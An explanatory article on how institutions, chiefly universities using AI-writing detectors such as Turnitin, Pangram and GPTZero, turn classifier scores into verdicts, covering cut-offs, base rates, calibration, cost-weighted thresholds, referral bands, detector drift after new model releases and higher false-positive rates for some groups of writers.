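# How institutions turn AI classifier scores into yes-or-no verdicts

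## The steps from a classifier's score to an institution's verdict

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into classes. Most classifiers take in an item, such as an essay, a photograph, a social media post or a record of what another program did, and return a score for how strongly it resembles one class rather than the other. AI detectors are classifiers that try to separate machine-made text, images or sound from the human-made kind. The institutions that use classifiers usually have to choose between two actions. A university either accuses a student or lets the mark stand, and a platform either takes a post down or leaves it up. A person, a rule or a default setting therefore has to turn the score into a verdict, the yes-or-no conclusion on which the institution acts.

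*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a manual page for the popular software library scikit-learn, divides classification into a statistical problem (predicting probabilities) and a decision problem (acting on them). For example, a person might estimate the chance of rain tomorrow, then use that estimate to decide whether to take an umbrella.

Schools and universities run student work through detectors to find undeclared AI writing. Fortune (2026) reported a 2025 survey in which 43% of US public school teachers in grades six to twelve used such tools regularly. Fact-checkers try them on suspect pictures, recordings and texts before telling readers whether something is fake. Platforms score posts and accounts in bulk, then remove, restrict or leave them. AI safety teams use monitors, classifiers or language models that score another AI system's behaviour for signs of misuse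 or misconduct. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) presents a monitor called Jev that returns probabilities.

### One essay on its way through a university

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines an undergraduate in a biology class who hands in a fluent, orderly essay. The instructor pastes it into a detector and seconds later sees "98% AI-generated". The process from essay to final punishment has eight steps: input, score, cut-off, flag, human reading, verdict, sanction and appeal. Suppose the university uses Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker includes an AI detector.

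The classifier's input is the finished essay, which leaves out most of how it was written. One student might ask an AI system to correct the grammar, another might write every sentence from an AI-generated outline, and a third might rebuild an AI draft paragraph by paragraph. Whoever labels the detector's training examples needs a rule for sorting such cases into "human" or "AI". As Schnell points out, a detector can be very accurate by that rule even if the rule has little to do with what the instructor wants to know. The vendor controls the labelling and also decides what counts as text. Turnitin, for example, excludes lists, headers, references, tables and anything that looks like formulas or code, and requires at least 300 words of prose. The university's administrator decides whether the detector runs.

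The score is already the result of many yes-or-no decisions. Turnitin's model gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1 and labels it "AI" if the number is above a threshold, which the company doesn't specify. The document's score is the percentage of sentences labeled "AI". The 98% is therefore a share of the text, not the probability that the student used AI. An essay with 49 of its 50 sentences labeled "AI" gets 98% whether those sentences barely clear the threshold or score close to 1. A rival product, Copyleaks, labels larger sections of text. Sheridan College's *Copyleaks*, a guide for teachers, warns that if a section contains enough AI-like text, the whole section counts as AI, including any assignment title or institutional name in it.

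The next step is to set a cut-off, or threshold, which is the score at or above which an item counts as positive. Turnitin shows an asterisk instead of a percentage when a whole document scores below 20%, to avoid false positives. This display rule has in effect become a cut-off. According to the staff guidance in the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, the company's validation tests treated a document as AI-written when its score exceeded 20%, and the university suggests that staff concentrate on results of 20% or more.

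Copyleaks offers three sensitivity levels. LeTourneau University's *Can I adjust the sensitivity level of AI detection?* gives the vendor's error rates as 0.010% false positives and 0.5765% false negatives at the most cautious level, and 0.1973% false positives and 0.063% false negatives at the most sensitive. An instructor at LeTourneau can change the level for a single assignment, so the same essay can be judged by a different cut-off in another class. Elsewhere, an administrator may have locked the settings using the "Admin Lock" described in Copyleaks' *Canvas Instructor Guide*.

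A flag means that an item's score has passed the cut-off. The essay at 98% raises one, and so would an essay at 21%. If the instructor's email to the department says only that the detector flagged the work, the department can't tell which of those scores the essay received. Below the cut-off, scores of 2% and 19% both appear as an asterisk.

When someone then reads the report, they can unintentionally change what the number means. The University of Wisconsin-Superior's *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection* tells instructors that a higher score makes AI generation or manipulation "more likely", which treats a share of text as something like a probability. The reader can also add information that the detector didn't have. The University of Melbourne tells staff to find other evidence before they allege anything, such as false references, a marked difference from the student's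 earlier work or unusual file metadata.

To find that a student broke the rules, an institution has to establish more than a text's resemblance to machine writing. Schnell breaks the reasoning into four claims: the text has features of machine writing, a machine produced it, this particular student used the machine, and that use was against the rules. None of these follows from the one before it without more evidence, and a detector can provide evidence for the first two at most. Karr, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran commercial detectors on published abstracts and found that they flagged 38 to 80% of those that an AI had only lightly edited. A rulebook may permit such editing, but the label "AI" doesn't distinguish it from a fully generated draft.

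Turnitin leaves the finding of misconduct to the instructor or reviewer. In many universities, a panel then decides the case and usually chooses the sanction as well. If the sanction is a zero for the assignment, the penalty is the same whether the panel was nearly certain or only just persuaded.

An appeal can use only the records kept from earlier steps. Students cannot see Turnitin's report unless an instructor downloads it and shares it with them. An appeal panel also cannot repeat the original test. The stored percentage doesn't change until someone resubmits the essay, and Turnitin changed the architecture of its English model in October 2026, so an essay from the previous spring would now go through a different detector. The new score would not settle whether the old one was right.

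### The two-by-two table

How much to trust a flag depends on counts that the report on a single essay cannot show. Suppose a university screens 10,000 essays, 2,000 of them AI-written, with a detector that flags 90% of the AI-written essays and 1% of the human-written ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human-written | 80 | 7,920 | 8,000 |
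| Total | 1,880 | 8,120 | 10,000 |

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a medical guide to the same arithmetic, uses the standard names for the four inner cells: true positives (1,800 here), false negatives or misses (200), false positives (80) and true negatives (7,920). These counts give four rates.

- The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that the detector flags: 80 of 8,000, or 1%.
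- The detection rate is the share of guilty items that it flags: 1,800 of 2,000, or 90%. Other writers call it recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate.
- The base rate is the share of all screened items that are guilty before any test: 2,000 of 10,000, or 20%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are guilty: 1,800 of 1,880, or 95.7%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In this table the false positive rate is 1%, but 4.3% of the flags, 80 in all, fall on students who wrote their own essays. That share would be higher if AI-written essays were rarer.

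The rates in the table are close to what vendors report. In tests from 2023 that the University of Melbourne cites, Turnitin measured a detection rate of 84.2% and a false positive rate of 0.7% for whole documents. The base rate is much harder to find. Half of the student work that Turnitin assessed showed "at least some" evidence of AI writing, according to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026), but that figure counts what the detector reported, so it includes false positives and leaves out misses. It may also include essays that are only partly AI-written. Even in the simplified example above, the share of essays the detector flags (18.8%) differs from the share that are AI-written (20%).

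Each cut-off gives a detector a false positive rate and a detection rate, which together make up its operating point. Moving the cut-off to catch more AI-written essays generally means flagging more human-written ones too. The cut-off's numerical value carries little information without these rates. In *IdeaLens* (2026), researchers used 80,000 human-written documents to tune several detectors to the same false positive rate of 1%. These detectors estimate the probability that a human wrote the document, so they flag low scores. ProseLens, which reads the text itself, needed a cut-off of 0.605, while the main version of IdeaLens, which reads an outline of the text's ideas, needed 0.137. ProseLens therefore flags a document that it scores at 0.6, even though that score, taken at face value, means a human more likely than not wrote it.

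A score can be read as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match actual frequencies. If a detector is calibrated, 80% of the essays it scores at 0.8 are AI-written. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) defines c(p) as the actual share of positives among items with score p, and calls a classifier calibrated when c(p) = p for every score it gives.

A classifier can rank cases well without being well calibrated. Jev, the monitor in *Just Ask Jev*, was close to calibrated when its developers pooled all their test sets. Within a typical test set, a random positive case outscored a random negative one about 90% of the time, but Jev's average probability differed from the true share of positives by 12.5 percentage points. A team could safely use such scores to decide what to look at first, but it would be a mistake to read a score of 0.8 as an 80%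 chance that a case is positive.

### Why the answer is so often yes or no

If scores hold more information than verdicts, an institution might do better to keep the score and never convert it. Philosophers of science argued over a similar idea in the 1950s. Richard Rudner held that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, so he concluded that acceptance always involves a value judgement. Richard Jeffrey quotes this argument in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956) and replies that if scientists make value judgements, then they neither accept nor reject hypotheses. On that view, their job can end with assigning a probability to the hypothesis.

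A university cannot stop at a graded probability, because it must either act on the essay or not. Doing nothing is also a decision, since the mark then stands. In the standard treatment, which *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* follows, the decision-maker assigns a value to each of the four outcomes in the table and acts when the probability is high enough that acting has the higher expected value.

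Sometimes a third answer, "undecided", is possible. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) develops classifiers with two cut-offs, which leave some cases undecided and control the error rates among the rest. Leaving cases undecided can make the remaining decisions much more accurate. When Jev's developers kept only the half of its decisions furthest from 0.5, median accuracy rose from 79.3% to 93.3%. They suggest passing the least confident cases to a judge or a human.

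But somebody then has to decide the inconclusive cases, which are the hard ones. According to *Reconciling Binary Replicates* (2025), "inconclusive" is a worthwhile answer only when indecision does sufficiently less harm than error. This is often true in medicine, where a further test may do less harm than a doubtful diagnosis. It may also be true for an instructor who has time to question the student about the essay, but probably not for one with 200 essays to mark by a deadline.

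### Cut-offs that nobody chose

The 98% essay passed at least two cut-offs before the instructor saw it, the one for sentences and the one at 20%, and the vendor set both. Software makers often set the cut-off. When a programmer asks scikit-learn for a class label, the software applies a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which is "most certainly not ideal for most use cases", according to its manual. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) regard 0.5 as a convention without a clear principle behind it. They find it well motivated when the two kinds of error do equal harm and the prediction model is correctly specified, and generally unjustified otherwise. A school that has never discussed cut-offs still has one, because the software applies a default. In Copyleaks at St. Petersburg College, the middle sensitivity level applies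 unless an instructor changes it, according to the college's help page, *How to Adjust the AI Content Detection Sensitivity in Copyleaks*.

Combining several outputs can also create a cut-off. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, estimates what fractions of a text are AI-written, AI-assisted and human. To get a single answer, the *IdeaLens* researchers followed the vendor's technical report and counted a text as AI if the AI-written fraction plus half of the AI-assisted fraction was at least 0.5. A text that is AI-assisted throughout scores exactly 0.5, so it counts as AI.

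*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) includes a scheme that runs 23 detectors on a scientific abstract and flags it if any one of them does. With each detector set to a false positive rate of 1%, the scheme's overall rate could be anywhere from 1% to 23%, depending on how much the detectors' errors overlap, so setting each cut-off separately does not amount to choosing the overall rate.

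Staffing can have the same effect. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes decisions that stand alone from decisions made under a fixed quota. If a review team can read 50 posts a day and starts with the highest scores, the cut-off is that day's fiftieth-highest score. A post that would be reviewed on a quiet day can then go unreviewed on a busy one.

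## How the cut-off is chosen

An institution that sets its own cut-off has to decide how many innocent people it will flag to catch one more guilty person. It can assign a weight to each kind of error, limit one kind, or flag only as many cases as its staff can handle. An institution can also accept the vendor's cut-off instead of setting its own. These methods can give very different cut-offs for the same scores.

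### Weighing a false accusation against a miss

Let p be the probability that an essay is AI-written, C_FP the cost of a false positive (accusing an honest student) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (missing an AI-written essay). Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. An accusation is wrong with probability 1 − p, so on average it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting the essay pass costs p × C_FN on average. Accusing is the cheaper choice when

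(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the university should accuse when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose the university thinks a false accusation is 19 times as bad as a miss. The cut-off is then 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. If a flag only leads someone to read the essay again, a false positive wastes a few minutes, and a miss might be four times as bad, which gives a cut-off of 0.2. An institution can therefore reasonably use a low cut-off to decide what to read and a high one to decide what to punish, as some large platforms do.

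The cut-off depends only on how bad a false positive is relative to a miss, so nobody has to express either in money. Many people would still struggle to say whether a false accusation is 19 times as bad as a miss or 99 times. It can help to start with a cut-off and work out the ratio it implies. A cut-off of t implies that a false positive is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a miss, so a university that accuses at 0.8 treats a false accusation as only four times as bad.

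The rule requires a probability, and a detector's score may not be one. Suppose that only 80% of the essays scored at 0.95 are AI-written. If a false accusation counts as 19 times as harmful as a missed case, accusing all the students who submitted them does an average of 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 units of harm per essay, while letting them all pass does 0.8. A university that treated the score as a probability would accuse the students and do nearly five times as much harm as it would by letting them pass. The rule can't be applied to Turnitin's percentage without further work, because that number is a share of the text.

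### Checking and repairing calibration

To check calibration, an analyst needs items whose true class is known. The analyst usually sorts them by score into bins, often ten, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its items that are positive. The average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin, is the expected calibration error. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each score and the outcome (1 or 0), so both poor ranking and poor calibration make it worse.

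*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) checks the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 in this way. The researchers plotted the share of documents with AI-written prose against the detector's score and found that Pangram was rarely wrong when it reported AI. They left out documents in which an AI had written up a person's ideas.

Calibration holds only for a similar mix of items. If a detector is calibrated on a test set that is half AI-written, but only a tenth of the essays at a university are, a score of 0.8 for an essay there means about a 31% chance that it is AI-written.

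If the scores don't match observed frequencies, the analyst can fit a function that corrects them, then apply it to new items. Temperature scaling does this with a single number, T. It converts the score s to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), divides by T and converts the result back. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Platt scaling fits a shift as well as a slope. Isotonic regression can fit any rising step function, but it needs more data. When there are two classes, temperature scaling leaves the order of the items unchanged, so it can't make a detector better at telling the classes apart.

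Fitting a temperature can also make calibration worse. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev to judge the answers of other AI systems. They fitted a temperature for each of three tasks on a small set of labelled examples, then tested it on new ones. The negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the probabilities are better, fell from 0.496 to 0.304 when Jev checked facts against evidence. It rose from 0.192 to 0.216 on ordinary comparisons of two answers and from 0.449 to 0.475 on difficult ones. The fitted temperatures ranged from 0.65 to 4.45, so a correction learned on one task could have been badly wrong for another.

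Universities rarely have the labelled essays this requires. They can be confident that an essay from 2019 is human-written, but they usually don't know which of last year's essays were AI-written.

### A cap on false positives

A university can measure false positives with only human-written texts. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that an institution start with a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept. It then finds a cut-off for each detector that stays within the cap on a sample of human-written text, and compares how much AI text the detectors miss. The method uses only the order of the scores, so they don't need to be calibrated, and detectors that use different scales can be compared.

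The economists Jabarian and Imas tested the idea on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, drawn from news, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, novels and résumés. Four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a matching set. The detectors were three commercial products (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and the open-source RoBERTa, which OpenAI had trained on the output of its early model GPT-2. The ranges in the table cover the four language models.

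| Detector | False positives, 0.5% cap | Misses, 0.5% cap | False positives, 1% cap | Misses, 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.50% | 0.10–0.35% | 1.00% | 0.05–0.30% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.55% | 0.8–23.0% | 1.04% | 0.4–13.7% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 100% | 0.71% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 0.50% | 99.7–99.9% | 1.00% | 99.5–99.8% |

Only Pangram stayed within the 0.5% cap on false positives and still caught nearly all the AI text. OriginalityAI went slightly over the cap and missed up to 23% of the AI text. GPTZero did well with a 1% cap but met the 0.5% cap only by flagging nothing. Its false positive rate was 0.71% at every cut-off tested from 0.1 to 0.9, so the human passages it wrongly flagged all had scores of at least 0.9. Raising the cut-off within that range therefore could not bring the rate down to 0.5%.

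These figures are less precise than they look. A rate of 0.5% is ten passages out of 1,992, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.24% to 0.92%. The researchers also chose the cut-offs on the same passages they used to measure the errors, which makes every detector look more accurate than it is. Their strictest cap, 0.01%, is about a fifth of one passage, so it allows no errors in a sample this size.

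Larger samples support the low false-positive figure for Pangram, at least at the vendor's own settings. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* reports one false positive in 5,000 scientific abstracts for version 3.3.2. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, while an open model flagged 1,593.

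A cap controls only the share of human-written texts that are flagged. At a university with 40,000 human-written essays a year, a 0.5% cap allows 200 false flags a year. The share of all flags that are false depends on how common AI writing is.

### Light edits

Jabarian and Imas suggest a strict cap on false positives for education, partly because it would leave room for tools such as Grammarly, whose corrections would be unlikely to raise a flag. In later tests, however, light AI editing often did raise one. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram, with a cut-off of 0.5, flagged none of their 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but 64% of the same abstracts after an AI had lightly revised them. According to *IdeaLens*, Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of human essays after a language model had made minor corrections. A detector can easily keep false positives on untouched human writing under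 the cap and still flag most students who had an AI check their grammar.

Karr and colleagues also varied the cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6 to see whether any setting kept three rates low at once. In their results for abstracts from 2023 to 2025, none did.

| Detector | Cut-off | Originals flagged | Light edits flagged | AI-labelled texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.4 | 15.8% | 85.1% | 10.5% |
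| Pangram | 0.5 | 14.9% | 80.1% | 13.5% |
| Pangram | 0.6 | 14.9% | 79.8% | 13.8% |
| GPTZero | 0.4 | 10.1% | 49.4% | 37.6% |
| GPTZero | 0.5 | 8.9% | 48.5% | 38.4% |
| GPTZero | 0.6 | 8.6% | 48.2% | 38.6% |

The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Some of the "originals" may have been written with AI, so the flags on them aren't necessarily false. The "light edits" came from a prompt to improve the prose and make it sound more human, so they went beyond grammar.

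No detector could have done well in both columns. Light edits make up a third of the AI-labelled texts in the last column, so a detector that flagged no light edits would miss at least 33% of those texts, even if it caught every abstract that the AI had written from scratch.

At a cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged 80% of the lightly edited abstracts and 97% of those that the AI wrote afresh from the article. A university that permits light edits but forbids AI-written abstracts would want a much larger gap between those rates, but moving the cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6 hardly changes the share of light edits flagged.

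### Newer language models

A cut-off can also go out of date. *Large Language Model Turnover* used 23 versions of language models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. It trained detectors on the rewrites and set each cut-off to flag 1% of a separate set of human-written abstracts. It then tested each detector on a version from the same company that was newer than any in the detector's training data.

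For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, the detectors caught more than 85% of the rewrites. For GPT-5 they caught 26.6%, and for Meta's Muse-Glimmer 3.8%. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards. Detection therefore failed at particular releases rather than declining steadily with age. It tended to fail where the new model's vocabulary differed most from the old one's.

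An institution that watches only its false positive rate wouldn't notice that its detector misses more AI writing after a company releases a new model. Human writing doesn't change with the release, so the detector still flags about 1% of it. The institution might mistake the drop in total flags for better behaviour by students.

Updating the detector also has drawbacks. Using 23 detectors, one for each version, caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts, because a flag from any one detector was enough. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human-written abstracts but missed 33.8% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Resetting the cut-offs of the 23 detectors together reduced their false positives to about the single detector's level, but they then missed one in six rewrites.

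Pangram 3.3.2, which flagged one human-written abstract in 5,000, missed 6.5% of the GPT-5 rewrites and 79.8% of the Muse-Glimmer ones. Both rates are far above the 0.10–0.35% in Jabarian and Imas's test, although the tasks differ as well as the models. In 2026, the NeurIPS conference used Pangram to screen its position papers and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. Authors who used a model that Pangram often misses had a better chance of passing the screen.

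### Cut-offs set by workload, accuracy or the vendor

When an institution sets the cut-off by how many cases it can review, it also implicitly sets how bad a false accusation is relative to a miss. Suppose a university can investigate 100 essays, and the hundredth on its list has a 60% probability of being AI-written. By the cost rule, the university is acting as if a false accusation were 1.5 times as bad as a miss. If it hires more investigators and works down to essays with a probability of 30%, the ratio falls to 0.43, though nobody has changed their mind about how bad a false accusation is.

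Others choose the cut-off with the best overall accuracy, which is the same as applying the cost rule with equal costs for both kinds of error. A common variant, Youden's J, picks the cut-off that maximises the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Jabarian and Imas sensibly used it to compare detectors at their best. If only 20% of essays are AI-written, though, one percentage point of false positives affects four times as many essays as one point of misses. Because Youden's J gives the two rates equal weight, a university that adopted it as policy would, oddly, be treating each false accusation as a quarter as bad as a miss.

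The best cut-off by this measure also varied widely with the kind of text. For Pangram, it was 0.0021 on restaurant reviews and 0.9994 on résumés, so a cut-off that works well on one kind of document may be useless on another.

Most users accept the vendor's default. Jabarian and Imas note that vendors don't disclose these cut-offs through their programming interfaces, so a user can learn what a default does only by testing it. Epoch AI, a research group, did so with the versions available in June 2026. It used 495 human passages, all published before 2022, by bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. (Even no flags in 495 passages is compatible with a true false positive rate of about 0.6%.)

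Epoch AI tested detectors on passages written by three recent language models. When the models were given a plain request, no detector missed more than 2 of 297 passages. When the models were shown five passages by a real author and told to imitate the style, the detectors missed between 30 and 53 of 297. In scientific writing, they missed 24 to 29%. A university that uses the default cut-off accepts these miss rates, which may change because vendors can update their detectors without notice.

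### Two cut-offs with an undecided band

An institution that can refer doubtful cases to someone else needs two cut-offs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the standard rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. The rule assigns a loss of 1 to an error of either kind and a loss of c, which is less than 0.5, to a referral. If p is the probability that an item is positive, calling it positive has an expected loss of 1 − p, and calling it negative has an expected loss of p. Referral has the lowest expected loss when both are above c, so the rule is to call the item positive if p is above 1 − c, call it negative if p is below c, and refer it otherwise. With c = 0.2, the institution refers items with p between 0.2 and 0.8.

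*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's approach to errors with unequal costs, which give two separate cut-offs. If C_R is the cost of a referral, the university should accuse the student when p is above 1 − C_R/C_FP and clear the student when p is below C_R/C_FN. With the earlier costs of 19 for a false accusation and 1 for a miss, and a cost of 0.5 for a conversation with the student, the university accuses above 0.974, clears below 0.5 and talks to everyone in between. Without the conversation, it would have accused everyone above 0.95 and cleared everyone below.

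Chow's rule doesn't require exact probabilities. With c = 0.2, a p of 0.88 leads to the same decision as a p of 0.96, since both are above 0.8. But the probabilities must fall on the right side of each cut-off, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites evidence that the rule does poorly when they are badly estimated. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an alternative that uses measured error rates. The analyst plots every operating point of the classifier (the ROC curve) and picks the two that give the lowest total cost.

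Li and colleagues tested referral with two models. Jev judged which of two answers was better, and GPT-6, a slower and more expensive model, decided instead whenever Jev's confidence was below a cut-off fixed in advance. On 1,610 new pairs, the combined system was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price. The system referred about 25% of the pairs in an ordinary set of comparisons and 65% in a difficult one, so an institution that fixes its cut-off in advance needs to plan for a similar variation in workload.

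Referring a middle band of scores to human review can catch only the errors that the classifier is unsure about. When Jev's confidence was 0.9 or more, it was wrong on 1.5% of the easy pairs but on 7.9% of the pairs in which the worse answer was more elaborately written. In the Jabarian and Imas test, GPTZero's false positive rate was the same at cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9, so no human passage scored between them. A university that referred every score in that range to a human reviewer would have caught none of the false positives.

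### Turning three labels into two

Some detectors offer a third answer, such as "mixed" or "AI-assisted". Anyone who needs a yes or no then has to decide whether to count it as AI. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, show how much can depend on that decision. They ran GPTZero and Pangram on the essays in 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. GPTZero labels each essay "AI", "mixed" or "human", with low, medium or high confidence. Essays from 2020 to 2022 came too early for applicants to have made much use of ChatGPT, so the researchers counted flags on them as false positives. The table gives the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay.

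| What counts as AI | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 56.1% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 60.0% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 4.0% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 71.5% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 6.4% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 75.6% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 45.9% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 6.3% | 7.2% | 11.9% | 63.0% |

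Estimates of the share of applicants who used AI in 2025 ranged from 46% to 76%, depending on the detector and the rule. Counting "mixed" as AI made Pangram's false positive rate many times higher. The researchers therefore kept only the two definitions with an average false positive rate below 1%, which were GPTZero's "AI" label with high confidence and Pangram's "AI" label. These definitions miss applicants who used AI for only part of an essay, which the programme also prohibited.

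The rates are high partly because each applicant submitted several essays and one flagged essay was enough to flag the applicant. For individual essays, the false positive rate in 2022 was 0.3% under the strictest GPTZero rule and 2.8% when Pangram's "mixed" label counted as a flag. If a university screens all of a student's work over a degree, the chance of at least one false flag is higher still.

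Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss, because none of its AI passages had a human part. Counting it as a detection would have cut Pangram's miss rate on imitated writing from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. It would have added no false positives, since neither detector labelled any of the 495 human passages "mixed". On the admissions essays, the same choice added many false positives, so a university can't rely on someone else's test to decide how to count "mixed".

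Published miss rates can also be based on opposite rules. In the study of 23 language-model versions, the researchers counted a rewrite as missed only when Pangram labeled it fully human. By that rule, Pangram missed 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer rewrites, and Epoch AI's rule could only have raised that figure.

### One cut-off, different groups of writers

A false positive rate is an average over everyone tested, and the rate for some groups can be far higher. Suppose the scores of honest writers in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on 0.2 in one group and on 0.3 in the other. A cut-off of 0.5 flags 0.13% of the first group and 2.3% of the second. Honest writers in the second group are falsely accused about seventeen times as often, even though their typical score is only modestly higher, because a strict cut-off flags only extreme scores.

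In the best-known study, from 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test. Overall, the detectors classed 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, according to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays, and that the detectors rarely made this mistake with native speakers. A likely reason is that some detectors looked for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words and phrases.

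Those results describe detectors from 2023. One of the seven was OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, the RoBERTa model that flagged about 90% or more of human passages at every fixed cut-off Jabarian and Imas tried. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts that Turnitin responded to the study by reporting that its own detector had a significantly higher false positive rate for non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. This is the company's own finding, and texts that short fall below its minimum length. The same paper notes that autistic writers may also be at risk, but the evidence it cites is so far anecdotal.

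Independent results for newer detectors are mixed. Using essays from before ChatGPT, Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero or Pangram had a higher false positive rate for international applicants, or for those who had to take an English test. In 2025, GPTZero flagged 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones, a gap that would have been easy to mistake for bias without the older essays. But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems labelled English learners' essays as machine-written more often. The problem remains, but it seems to depend heavily on the detector.

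*Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 13 detectors' scores for 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers before and after professional editing. The author and content stayed the same, so any change in score came from the style. Some detectors gave the edited version a lower AI score and others a higher one, and the shift was large enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13. Professional editing could therefore make one detector less likely to flag a writer's work and another more likely to flag it.

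Academic fields may differ too. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts that Karr and colleagues tested and 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts. The researchers connect high scores with long and academic words. But Pangram flagged none of the older abstracts, so some of the gap probably reflects real use of AI, unless the style of theology has changed a great deal since 2015.

The share of AI-written text that a detector misses also varies between groups. ProseLens, the text-based detector from *IdeaLens*, had its cut-off set on English documents. It caught 98.9% of AI-written documents on standard benchmarks but 82.5% across 24 other languages. The gap can also depend on the detector. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of AI-written texts in languages other than English, while an open model caught 36.3% of the same texts.

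### Whether diversity sets a limit on every detector

Garland argues that better engineering cannot remove the problem, because a university doesn't know how each student normally writes. Some students may happen to write much as an AI does, and a detector given only one finished text cannot distinguish their writing from an AI's.

He measures closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same event. It is 0 if a student and an AI produce texts with identical probabilities and 1 if their texts never overlap. A flag is one such event. If the distance between them is 0.05, a detector's flag rates for the AI and for the student can differ by at most five percentage points. It follows that

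average false positive rate ≥ share of students close to the AI × (detection rate − distance).

In Garland's example, 10% of students are within 0.05 of the AI and the detector catches 80% of AI text. The false positive rate must then be at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5%, or 750 false accusations for every 10,000 honest students tested. A guarantee that covers each student individually is harder to keep. If one student is within 0.05 of the AI and the university guarantees that no student faces a false positive rate above 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI text.

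The mathematics is sound, so the conclusion depends on how many students really are that close. Garland says that nobody has measured this and that his numbers are illustrative. He argues that a share of 5 to 20% is plausible at diverse universities, partly because the detectors of 2023 misclassified so many TOEFL essays. Those errors are weak support, because a poor detector can confuse two kinds of text that a better one separates easily. Garland warns elsewhere that a classifier's failure doesn't prove that two groups are close.

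His formula can also be rearranged to calculate, from measured error rates, the largest share of writers who could be close to the AI. With false positives capped at 0.5%, Pangram caught at least 99.65% of the AI text in the Jabarian and Imas test. At most 0.005/(0.9965 − 0.05), or about 0.5%, of the human writing could therefore have been within 0.05 of the AI, a twentieth of the share in Garland's example. Those passages came from novels, news and reviews, so the figure doesn't apply directly to students. The admissions essays are closer to the case he has in mind. Pangram's "AI" label had a false positive rate of about 0.1% or less on them. Nobody could check how many of the fully AI-written essays it caught, but if it caught at least 80%, at most about 0.13% of the human writing could have been that close.

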